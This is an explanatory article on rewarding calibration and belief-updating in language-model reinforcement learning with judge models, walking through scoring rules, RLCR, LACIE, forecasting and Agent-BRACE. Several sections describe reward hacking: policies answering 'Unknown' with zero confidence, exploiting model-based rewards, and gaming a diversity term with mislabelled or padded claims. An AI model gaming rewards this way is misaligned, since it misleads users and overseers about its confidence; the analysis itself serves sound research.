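# Using a judge model to reward calibration during training, and how judge bias distorts the reward

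## Calibration, belief-updating and judge models

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. Meteorologists were concerned with it long before language models, the programs behind chat assistants, existed. Researchers now apply the idea to these models because a model can write "70% sure" beside its answers without being right about 70% of the time.

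Developers can try to improve a model's calibration through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, receives a score, and shifts towards the sort of text that scored higher. Sometimes a short program can compute the score by comparing the model's answer with an answer key. Often no program can, because the task is to assess something like whether the model changed its mind sensibly after reading a new document, which is hard to reduce to comparing strings. Developers may then use a second language model, the judge, to do the scoring.

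### Calibration and accuracy

If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the forecaster is calibrated on that set. If only four happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all ten happen, the forecaster was underconfident. But ten is a small sample. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, so six or eight is very little evidence of miscalibration. Measuring calibration takes far more forecasts.

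The same test works for any number presented as a probability. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) explains it, about 80% of the responses that receive a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Accuracy is how often the answers are right, regardless of the confidence stated with them. *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, treats accuracy and calibration as distinct concepts. Suppose Ana answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and claims certainty every time, while Boris gets 50 right and says "50%" every time. Ana is far more accurate, but only Boris is calibrated, because his stated confidence matches how often he is right. Someone could also be perfectly calibrated without being any help, by getting every question wrong and giving each answer 0% confidence.

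Researchers often summarize calibration with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) uses ten groups. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 45 (75%) right, and answers another 40 with a stated confidence of 60% and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

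A model can have an ECE of zero even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to double-check. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and states 50% confidence in every one. Its ECE is zero, but readers can't use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A second model, also right half the time, states 90% confidence in half its answers and 10% in the rest, and is right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but readers can see which answers to check. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but never treat it as decisive in a comparison, since even a predictor that always repeats the base rate (the overall share of right answers) scores zero once calibrated.

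### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, solves that problem. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. The model that always writes "50%" averages 0.25, while the model that separates its good answers from its bad ones averages 0.09.

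The Brier score therefore depends on knowledge as well as calibration. Ana's certainty is unjustified, but she still averages 0.10, against 0.25 for Boris, because she knows more. She would have averaged 0.09 if she had said "90%" each time.

The Brier score is attractive for training because it is *strictly proper*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability she actually believes, and strictly proper if every other statement scores worse on average.

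| Stated probability | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The average weights the "right" column by 0.6 and the "wrong" column by 0.4. Stating 0.6 costs 0.24, and bluffing at 1.0 costs 0.40.

In general, if *p* is the true chance and *r* the stated one, the average penalty is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper on confidence reports, also uses this split. The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the question and does not depend on *r*. The term (*r* − *p*)² comes from misreporting and is zero only when *r* equals *p*. In the example, the unavoidable part is 0.24, and the bluffer's misreporting adds 0.16.

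In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call that extra 0.16 the miscalibration penalty, which is the expected reward a model gives up by stating a number other than the true probability. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the same for overshooting and undershooting by equal amounts. It is large for gross bluffing but very small near the truth. Stating 0.65 when the true probability is 0.6 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025.

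Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.40. A model trained on this score would drift towards claiming certainty about everything it thought more likely than not. Tan and colleagues describe a published reward for language models that uses an absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and they count it among the rewards that are not proper.

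Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its belief honestly, but the rule does not improve the belief itself. The term "true chance" is also imprecise here. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once a model has written its answer, that answer is already right or wrong, so the objective probability is 0 or 1. The 0.6 describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power.

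### Changing one's mind by the right amount

A single confidence describes belief at one moment, but conversations and research tasks go on for many steps, and a good reasoner's confidence should change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is the standard for how much it should change. The reasoner starts with a probability for each possibility, multiplies each by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior, the probabilities that the evidence so far supports.

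One of four cups hides an object, and each cup starts with probability 1/4 of being the one. Someone who does not know where the object is lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing. That result would be impossible if the object were under cup 1 or cup 3, so we multiply those two probabilities by 0. It would be certain if the object were under cup 2 or cup 4, so we multiply those by 1. This leaves 0, 1/4, 0 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each by 1/2 gives the posterior, in which cups 2 and 4 each have probability 1/2.

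Evidence is seldom that conclusive. Suppose somebody holds a metal detector over cup 2, and it beeps 80% of the time when the object is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. If it beeps, Bayes' rule multiplies each cup's prior probability by the chance of a beep, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for cup 2 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for cup 4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives cup 2 a probability of 80%.

Good belief-updating means taking in the new evidence, moving in the direction it points, and moving by the amount it warrants. A reasoner who still says 50% after the beep has ignored it. One who drops to 30% has taken it in but moved the wrong way. One who jumps to 99% has moved the right way but much too far, and one who rises only to 55% has moved too little, though this error is less serious.

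Calibration alone does not guarantee any of this. Over many games the object is under cup 2 a quarter of the time, so a player who always says "25%" for cup 2, whatever the lifted cups show, is perfectly calibrated across all the games, like the base-rate forecaster. But in the games where cups 1 and 3 turn out to be empty, the right figure is 50%. In those games her average Brier score is 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50%".

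A language model's *stated belief*, which is what it writes about how likely something is, may not match what its internal computation represents. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites earlier research that found language models have internal states correlated with uncertainty. A score computed from the text measures only the stated belief.

### One turn of the training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating a short cycle thousands of times, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model being trained, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and writes a response. Something scores the response, and the score becomes the *reward*, which training pushes the policy to increase. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, and the cycle starts again with another prompt.

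A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since an easy prompt might earn 0.9 for almost anything. One popular solution, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several different responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The quantity that counts is the *group-relative advantage*: a response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses to that prompt. Say four responses earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The others average 0.5 for the best response, so its advantage is +0.4. The worst gets −0.4 and the two in the middle get 0. (GRPO as usually written subtracts the average of the whole group, the response itself included. With four responses that shrinks each advantage by a quarter and changes no sign.)

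The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In basic GRPO, every word of a response shares the same advantage, so a good sentence in a bad response becomes less likely along with the rest of it. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. After the division, rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so a small difference between responses can change the policy as much as a large one. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on how such updates should work, notes that how useful the estimate is depends on the size of the group, the diversity of the rewards and the method of computing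 the spread. Agnihotri and Kapoor skip the division, so their rewards enter the update on their original scale.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. The model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million responses. People could hardly grade them all at that pace, so the scoring has to be automatic.

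### Where the judge comes in

A judge model is a language model that reads another model's output and returns a score or a verdict. In the basic method Lambert describes, an existing model is given the prompt, the responses, and written instructions on how to judge them, much as a human grader would be. During training, the judge replaces the answer-checking program that would otherwise determine the reward. The later steps (the averaging, the advantages, and the update) work the same either way.

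The update depends on the reward and the probability of the text, not on what the developer intended. Any feature of the responses that goes along with higher rewards therefore becomes more common, whether or not anybody asked for it. Guo and colleagues write that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization", and this holds even when the scoring is flawless. For example, a program may correctly give 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, so training on it encourages confident guessing.

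Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, trained the same small model on the same mathematics problems several times, with eight responses to each prompt, and changed only the source of the reward. When coin flips set the reward, accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose by 0.65 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When the reward came from a judge without access to the reference answers, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% achieved by training on the answer key. This is strong evidence that a judge's score can steer training, but it leaves open whether a judge can teach honest confidence, since the judge scored whether answers were correct, FuturixAI built the judge, and the experiment trained only one small model.

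Guo and colleagues warn that a reward from a model is easier to exploit than one from fixed rules, and becomes more so as training goes on, because the policy may find shortcuts to a high score. In the last stage of training R1, they used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to this kind of exploitation.

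Anyone who wants to train calibration or belief-updating with a judge therefore has to decide whether the training loop needs a judge and, if so, where it should go. They also need to know what the judge's score measures and how the judge's errors affect the policy over thousands of updates.

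## Deciding whether a judge is needed, and for which job

Running a judge takes computing time, and its mistakes become errors in the reward, so developers do better without one wherever a program can do the scoring. A program is enough if it can check the answer and the policy outputs its confidence as a number, because a proper scoring rule can then compute the reward from that number and whether the answer is correct.

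Otherwise, a judge can supply what is missing. Each row of this table leaves more to the judge's opinion than the one above it, so a developer can read down and use the first row that fits the task.

| What the developer wants to score | What the reward needs | What the judge receives | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable answer with a numerical confidence | An answer key and a proper scoring rule | (no judge) | (no judge) |
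| A free-text answer with a numerical confidence | A reference answer and a proper scoring rule | The answer and the reference | Match or no match |
| Claims about facts the policy cannot see | A record of those facts | The claims and the facts | True or false for each claim |
| Confidence expressed in prose | An answer key | The response with the answer removed | The probability of accepting the answer |
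| A change of belief after new evidence | Written grading criteria | The evidence and the beliefs before and after it | Grades |

A developer can often move a task up the table. If the policy writes a percentage beside its answer, the developer doesn't have to interpret its tone. A list of accepted spellings can replace a judge that matches names. If the developer builds the task so that Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior, as in the cup game, a program can score changes of belief too.

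### When a scoring rule is enough

The best-known reward of this kind is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer earns −0.64 at the same confidence and 0 at 0% confidence.

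The second term is the Brier score, which would be a bad reward by itself because the policy could write nonsense, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score every time. An honest attempt with a chance *p* of being right would lose *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so the policy would do better to fail on purpose unless it was certain of the answer. Adding a point for a right answer changes the average to *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the policy does best by giving its best answer and stating its real confidence.

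Damani and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, as long as the bonus for a right answer is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, where the penalty for a wrong answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to being wrong. This penalty has no upper limit. With that score and a bonus of one point, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than deliberately failing.

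The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, trained separately on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on mathematics problems. Programs checked all the answers. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The last two rows show average results on six other datasets that the HotpotQA-trained models were not trained on.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
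|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the gain comes from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

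Tan and colleagues later compared thirteen reward schemes on three small models and four datasets of reading and mathematics questions, but used only one of the models on all four datasets. They were looking for *confidence reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to answer wrongly with low confidence because this gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. When the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Some policies ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

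Doubling the weight of the Brier term in RLCR brings the problem back. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of success is below one half. At 30% it is −0.12, so the policy gets more reward by giving up. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, accuracy under this reward was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for training on correctness alone. The policy had apparently learned which questions to abandon. The same reward wiped out accuracy on one mathematics dataset and did almost no harm on another, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

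The schemes that Tan and colleagues had proved safe from this kind of hacking mostly stayed close to correctness-only training in accuracy. But on the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, one of them scored only 33% on easy problems, against 53% for correctness-only training, so a reward with the right optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it.

They also found that proper scoring rules can push a policy's errors in different directions. Some rules penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and policies trained on them were generally less overconfident than policies trained on rules that do the reverse. The original RLCR reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and *RL-ARC* still builds on it.

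Forecasts of yes-or-no events are simpler still, because the policy gives only a probability and can't gain reward by choosing a wrong answer. The logarithmic score therefore needs no bonus for correctness. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses this score to train a forecaster on real-world outcomes.

### Matching a free-text answer to a reference

Many questions about the future have more than two possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 52,000 questions that other language models wrote from news articles. One of their examples asks who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the reference answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

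The policy writes a short answer and a probability. A program that compared strings would reject "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" when the reference answer is "Geoffrey Hinton", so Chandak and colleagues use the small model Qwen3-4B as a judge. They instruct it to match strictly while allowing for capitalization and common aliases. The judge checks only whether the two answers match, not whether the stated probability was sensible. A formula then combines its verdict with that probability.

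This leaves very little to the judge's opinion. The reference answers are usually one to three words long and never numbers, and people rarely disagree about whether two names refer to the same person. Errors are also easy to find by hand. Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's gradings matched those of a larger judge about 97% of the time, and that manual checks found both judges accurate in at least 95% of cases. Up to one verdict in twenty could still be wrong, and a later section explains how such errors affect the confidence the policy learns.

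The experiment also showed a practical weakness in RLCR. The policy trained on that reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with honestly stated confidence has a higher expected reward than "Unknown", but only slightly higher on hard questions. If the guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward is only 0.05² = 0.0025. The researchers added a second point for right answers, which raised that expected reward to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so stating confidence honestly still maximizes the expected reward.

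To check that the model had not merely learned the training judge's quirks, Chandak and colleagues used the larger judge, Llama-4-Scout, for the final test. On 302 new questions, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. This is good evidence that a judge can replace string matching without undermining the scoring rule, at least when the answers are short names and places.

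### Checking claims against a hidden truth

A longer response may contain a dozen claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. Tan and colleagues describe a training method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the policy attaches a confidence to each sentence. The reward is a logarithmic score that depends on that confidence and on a verdict about whether the sentence is factually correct. The judge's job in such a scheme is to give that verdict. Agent-BRACE, covered in the next section, is another method of this kind.

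The judge has more to decide here than when it matches names. Suppose the object in the cup game is under cup 4, and the policy, after hearing the misleading beep, writes, "Cups 1 and 3 are empty. The object is probably under cup 2." A judge given the object's location can easily mark the first sentence true. The second is harder to mark, because the object is not under cup 2, but 80% was the right probability for cup 2 given the policy's evidence.

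The developer can avoid the difficulty by having the policy write "The object is under cup 2" with a probability of 80% beside it. The judge then only has to mark the claim as false, and the scoring rule computes the reward from that verdict and the stated probability. The judge still has some discretion, since a sentence can be partly true or contain several claims, but people who disagree with its verdict can check the facts.

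### Reading confidence out of prose

People who use chat assistants often see no confidence percentage, so they infer how sure the model is from phrases such as "I think", the amount of detail, and an authoritative tone. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early attempt to train this kind of confidence, used a second language model as a simulated listener.

The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions and had a model write ten responses to each. The listener received the question and one response and returned the probability that it would accept the answer. It was told to ignore what it knew about the subject but had trouble doing so. The researchers therefore replaced the answer in each response with a note that it had been removed, so that the listener would judge by the phrasing. A separate program checked the answer against the accepted spellings.

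The researchers turned the listener's probability into a decision by setting a threshold (0.66 for their listener) and ranked the responses to each question:

1. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank.
2. Right answers that it rejected came next.
3. Wrong answers that it accepted came last.

They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The listener had scored all the responses before training began, unlike in the live loop described earlier.

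Before training, the listener's probabilities barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the original Mistral-7B model, a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training raised this to 74%. Because the same listener supplied both the training data and the test scores, the increase alone does not show that people find the responses clearer.

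Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore asked five people to accept or reject answers to questions they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the trained one, out of slightly fewer than 80 questions each. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only trivia questions. The trained model also gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions in the automatic test, compared with less than 1% before training.

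Here the answer key determines whether an answer is right, but there is no key for how confident a sentence sounds, so the judge's reading of tone directly shapes the prose. In one example, the trained model answered that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December, claimed 100% confidence, and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener may have found this convincing, but a user might find it rude.

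Counting words that express certainty would be simpler than using a judge. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) included a rule-based bonus for such words in a reward designed to make a model agree with planted wrong answers. ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sahoo computed ECE from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options, so the result is little evidence of how confident the model's prose became. A word list would also miss most of what the listener in LACIE could pick up, such as an invented backstory that makes an answer sound well informed.

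### Grading a change of belief

The remaining job is to grade whether the policy took the newest evidence into account and changed its belief by a reasonable amount. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a judge for this in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, where they train a model to forecast real events by searching the web.

They chose not to rely on outcomes because events can take weeks or months to resolve, and good reasoning can still lead to a wrong forecast. In 150 research runs by existing models, forecasts from runs with reasoning errors were about as accurate as those from runs without them.

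Their policy works in segments. It searches for a while, then writes down its current probabilities, the evidence so far, its past searches, and the questions still open. The program then clears the raw search results, and the policy continues from these notes. The judge, GLM-5.2, reads the question, one segment, and the notes before and after it, but never the outcome. It grades five aspects of the work: the searching, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities, and the accuracy of the notes. Each aspect has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

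The judge grades probabilities on whether the numbers have a defensible basis and whether the updates reflect the evidence. Keeping a forecast unchanged is fine if the search turned up no reason to revise it. Suppose the judge gives 2, 1 and 1 on the three probability criteria, for a total of 4/6, and 5/6 on each of the other four aspects. The reward is the average of the five scores, 0.80. If the judge grades the update one point lower, the reward falls to 0.77. A serious violation, such as an invented fact or an invalid probability, sets the whole reward to −1.

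No reference answer exists for that point, so this job leaves far more to the judge's opinion than matching names does. In the cup game we could calculate the right update because we knew the detector's error rates, but nobody knows the corresponding figures for a newspaper report about coalition talks. One competent forecaster might move from 50% to 60% after reading it and another to 75%. The judge has to estimate how far the report should move the forecast before it can decide whether the policy moved too far, and we could not check its judgment of this particular step even after learning the eventual outcome.

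The argument for grading each segment anyway is that the policy gets feedback on the work it has just done, without noise from what happens afterwards. Chai and colleagues prove that this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but only if the score for a segment equals the change in the expected final reward. They describe that condition as a theoretical target and don't claim that their grading criteria meet it.

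After learning to write notes by imitating examples, but before the judge-scored training, the model had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better) on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. Judge-scored training lowered it to 0.176 with GRPO and 0.151 with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a learned estimate of the expected reward in place of the group average. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the PPO model scored 0.147, compared with 0.162 before the training and 0.134 for the market's own prices. All 26 of its forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct.

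These gains do not show that the judge recognizes good updates, because they come from the whole set of criteria, and probabilities make up only a fifth of the grade. The same criteria did less well when the judge gave one reward for an entire research run. In that version, PPO lowered accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 69.8% to 65.1%, while GRPO raised it to 73.8%. These models had not first learned from the examples, which may partly explain why the criteria did less well.

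## Running a judge inside the training loop

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to play text adventures. The model reads a short description of a room, types a command such as "open plain door", and reads what happens. It never sees the whole map, so it has to keep track of what it has found out and what it is only guessing.

Agent-BRACE splits the work of playing a game between two models, whereas the usual approach feeds one model the game's entire, growing history at every turn. The belief model reads the goal, its previous notes and the latest observation, and writes a *belief state*, a list of short claims about the game world. The action model reads the goal, the list and the latest observation, and chooses a command. Singh and colleagues call only the action model the policy model, but training changes both, so both are policies.

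Every claim carries one of seven certainty words: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The instructions tie each word to a kind of evidence. "Confirmed" is for something the model observed this turn, "probable" for something it infers from the goal or a strong pattern, and "unknown" for something it has no evidence about. The list of claims must cover the player's location, the known exits, the objects that matter for the goal, the inventory, and progress so far, and it may not contain plans.

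The belief model first imitated examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to learn this format. Then both models learned together by playing. A program could determine the action model's reward, which was 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so only the belief model's reward needed a judge.

### The belief model's reward

After every turn, the belief model receives

format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

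Each of the five terms lies between 0 and 1. A program computes format, diversity and success. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, supplies tracking and correctness.

For tracking, the judge reads the previous belief state, the new observation and the new belief state, but not the true state of the game. It counts the new facts that the belief model captured, the new facts that it missed or got wrong, and the stale claims, meaning old claims that the observation contradicts but the belief model left alone. Tracking is then

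captured / (captured + missed) × (1 − stale / all claims)

Scoring correctness takes two more judge calls. In the first, the judge splits the belief state into separate claims with their certainty words. In the second, it compares them with the true state of the game. A claim counts as correct (1 point) if it is true and its certainty word is appropriate, partially correct (half a point) if it is true but the certainty word is far too strong or too weak, and incorrect (0) if it is false. The judge sets aside claims it cannot verify, and correctness is the average score of the rest.

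A false claim scores 0 whatever its certainty word, so the word affects this term only when the claim is true. If the key is not in the library, saying it is "doubtful" that the key is there scores 0, and so does saying it is "confirmed". A proper scoring rule would penalize "doubtful" much less than "confirmed".

Diversity measures how evenly the claims are spread over the seven words. It is 1 if every word appears equally often and 0 if all the claims share one word. Singh and colleagues added it to stop the belief model from giving every claim the same word. Success is 0 if the player loses. If the player wins, it is a number that starts at 1 and shrinks with each turn. Format is 1 for a valid list and 0 for an invalid one.

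### One turn with numbers

In one of the paper's examples, taken from a cooking game, the player is in a pantry, has read that the shelf is empty, and has just opened a door leading south. The belief model wrote seven claims. The verdicts in this table are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Certainty word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in the pantry | confirmed | correct |
| There is an exit to the south | confirmed | correct |
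| The plain door is open | confirmed | correct |
| The player is carrying nothing | confirmed | correct |
| The pantry has a shelf, which is empty | probable | partially correct |
| Whether the shelf holds anything | unknown | partially correct |
| Where the cookbook is | unknown | correct |

Both claims about the shelf are too cautious, because the player had already seen that it was empty. (Singh and colleagues present the shelf's contents as something genuinely unknown, which is a mistake.)

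The new observation contained three facts: the player's location, the open door and the empty inventory. The belief model captured all three and kept no outdated claims, so tracking is 1. Correctness is (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.86. The program measures diversity as entropy divided by its maximum. The entropy is 0.96 for a list with four, one and two claims under three words, and the maximum for seven words is 1.95, so diversity is 0.96 / 1.95 = 0.49. If the player goes on to win and the discount makes success worth 0.90 at this turn, the reward is ¼ (1 + 0.86 + 0.49 + 0.90) = 0.81.

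If the list had still included the claim that the door was closed, tracking would have been 2/3 × 6/7 = 0.57. Correctness would have fallen too, to 0.71, because the stale claim is false. The reward would be 0.67. Losing the game lowers it even more, to 0.59, though the belief state is the same.

### What diversity rewards when nothing is in doubt

Late in a game, the player may have seen everything that matters. Suppose the belief model then makes seven true claims, all settled by the evidence. The honest label for each is "confirmed", so the list's diversity is 0 and its reward can't exceed 0.75, even with full marks for everything else.

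Now suppose the belief model makes the same seven claims but uses a different certainty word for each. Even if the judge detects all six bad labels and gives each of those claims half a point, correctness is 4/7 = 0.57. Diversity rises to 1, and the reward becomes ¼ (1 + 0.57 + 1 + 1) = 0.89. The belief model gets a higher reward for the worse list because a true claim with a bad label loses only half a point.

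The belief model can also raise diversity without mislabelling anything. It could add a few pointless claims that the judge can't verify, such as that the house is unlikely to be haunted, without lowering its correctness average, because the average excludes unverifiable claims.

We don't know how much of this happened. During training, diversity rose from about 0.3 to 0.65, while correctness rose from about 0.2 to 0.65. Within a game, the share of "confirmed" claims grew from 21% to 52%, so the belief model did respond to evidence. But Singh and colleagues did not test removing only the diversity term.

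### Results, with and without the judge

The games come from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Quest games require the player to go through several rooms to fetch an object, Treasure games to search a maze, and Cooking games to find a recipe and prepare the meal. Singh and colleagues trained only on Quest games, with at most 15 turns each, and tested on 200 harder games of each kind, with up to 100 turns each.

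Agent-BRACE won an average of 72.8% of the test games with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model. The strongest baseline trained by reinforcement learning, a single model that chose actions from the full history, won 58.3% and 74.0%, which is 14.5 and 5.3 points lower. The larger model's gain did not extend to Cooking, where it won 69.0%, slightly less than the same model without training (69.5%).

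These results come from the whole system, which has two models, a list of beliefs and a five-term reward. Singh and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what it contributes. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a belief state | 74.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Full Agent-BRACE | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
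| No tracking or correctness | 72.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| No tracking, correctness, diversity or format | 59.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 60.8% |

The main text's evidence for the "state rewards" is the last row and a fall from 72.8% to 71.3% for the smaller model. But that version drops four terms at once, two of which are computed by a program, so the comparison can't isolate the judge's contribution.

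An appendix reports the more useful experiment, which drops only the two judged terms. Average success then falls by 4 points, and it falls by another 14.5 when diversity and format are dropped too. This suggests that the judge made a modest difference and that the terms that needed no judge mattered more. The judged terms raised success by 16 points on Quest and 9 on Treasure but lowered it by 13 on Cooking. Perhaps the judged terms fitted the belief model too closely to games like the ones it trained on, though one comparison on one model can't establish that.

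The certainty words themselves seem to help. Average success fell to 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger one when only "confirmed" and "unknown" were available.

### Did the belief model become calibrated?

Singh and colleagues also claim that the belief model becomes better calibrated as a game goes on. They assigned each certainty word a probability, including about 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable", 0.5 for "possible", 0.25 for "doubtful" and 0 for "unknown". The judge then decided which claims were true. The average Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to about 0.28 by step 14.

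A score of 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 that random guessing would get, so the paper is wrong to describe this as well below that baseline. A model that gave every claim a 50% chance would have scored better at every step.

The score may be unfair to the belief model, however, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of 0. "Unknown" is supposed to mean that there is no evidence, whereas a probability of 0 means certainty that the claim is false. If the claim is that the cookbook's location is unknown, it is unclear what the 0 should apply to. According to the appendix, the judge counted 68% of "unknown" claims as true in steps 0–4 and 54% in steps 10–15, and each claim counted as true adds the maximum penalty of 1.

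If "unknown" appeared in 40% of the early claims (a made-up figure), those claims would account for 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.27 of the score of 0.40. Treating "unknown" as 50% would cut that to 0.10 and lower the score to 0.23. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, does something similar when its program can't read a belief. It spreads the probability evenly over the possibilities and flags the case.

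The fall in the Brier score is not good evidence that calibration is improving either. Part of the score comes from the uncertainty of the question, and that part shrinks as the player sees more of the world. The score would also fall if the belief model used "unknown" less often.

Another problem is that the same judge supplied both the reward and the truth labels. The judge had access to the true state of the game, which limits its errors. But if it repeatedly marked some kind of false claim as true during training, the belief model could have learned to make such claims, and the judge would mark them as true in this test too. TextWorld has a complete record of each game world, so a program could have checked at least the simple claims about doors, rooms and inventory.

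The best evidence for calibration is at the top of the scale, where the judge found at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims true. The player mostly uses these words for things it has observed directly, so we should expect high accuracy. Singh and colleagues interpret the rest of the scale as underconfident, which they consider safer than overconfidence because a cautious player keeps exploring. For "unknown", that interpretation depends on the doubtful choice of 0 as its value.

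### Judging every turn or only the end

Agent-BRACE plays 16 games per training batch, with up to 15 turns each. At three judge calls per turn, a single update takes up to 720 calls, compared with 16 if the judge scored each game once at the end.

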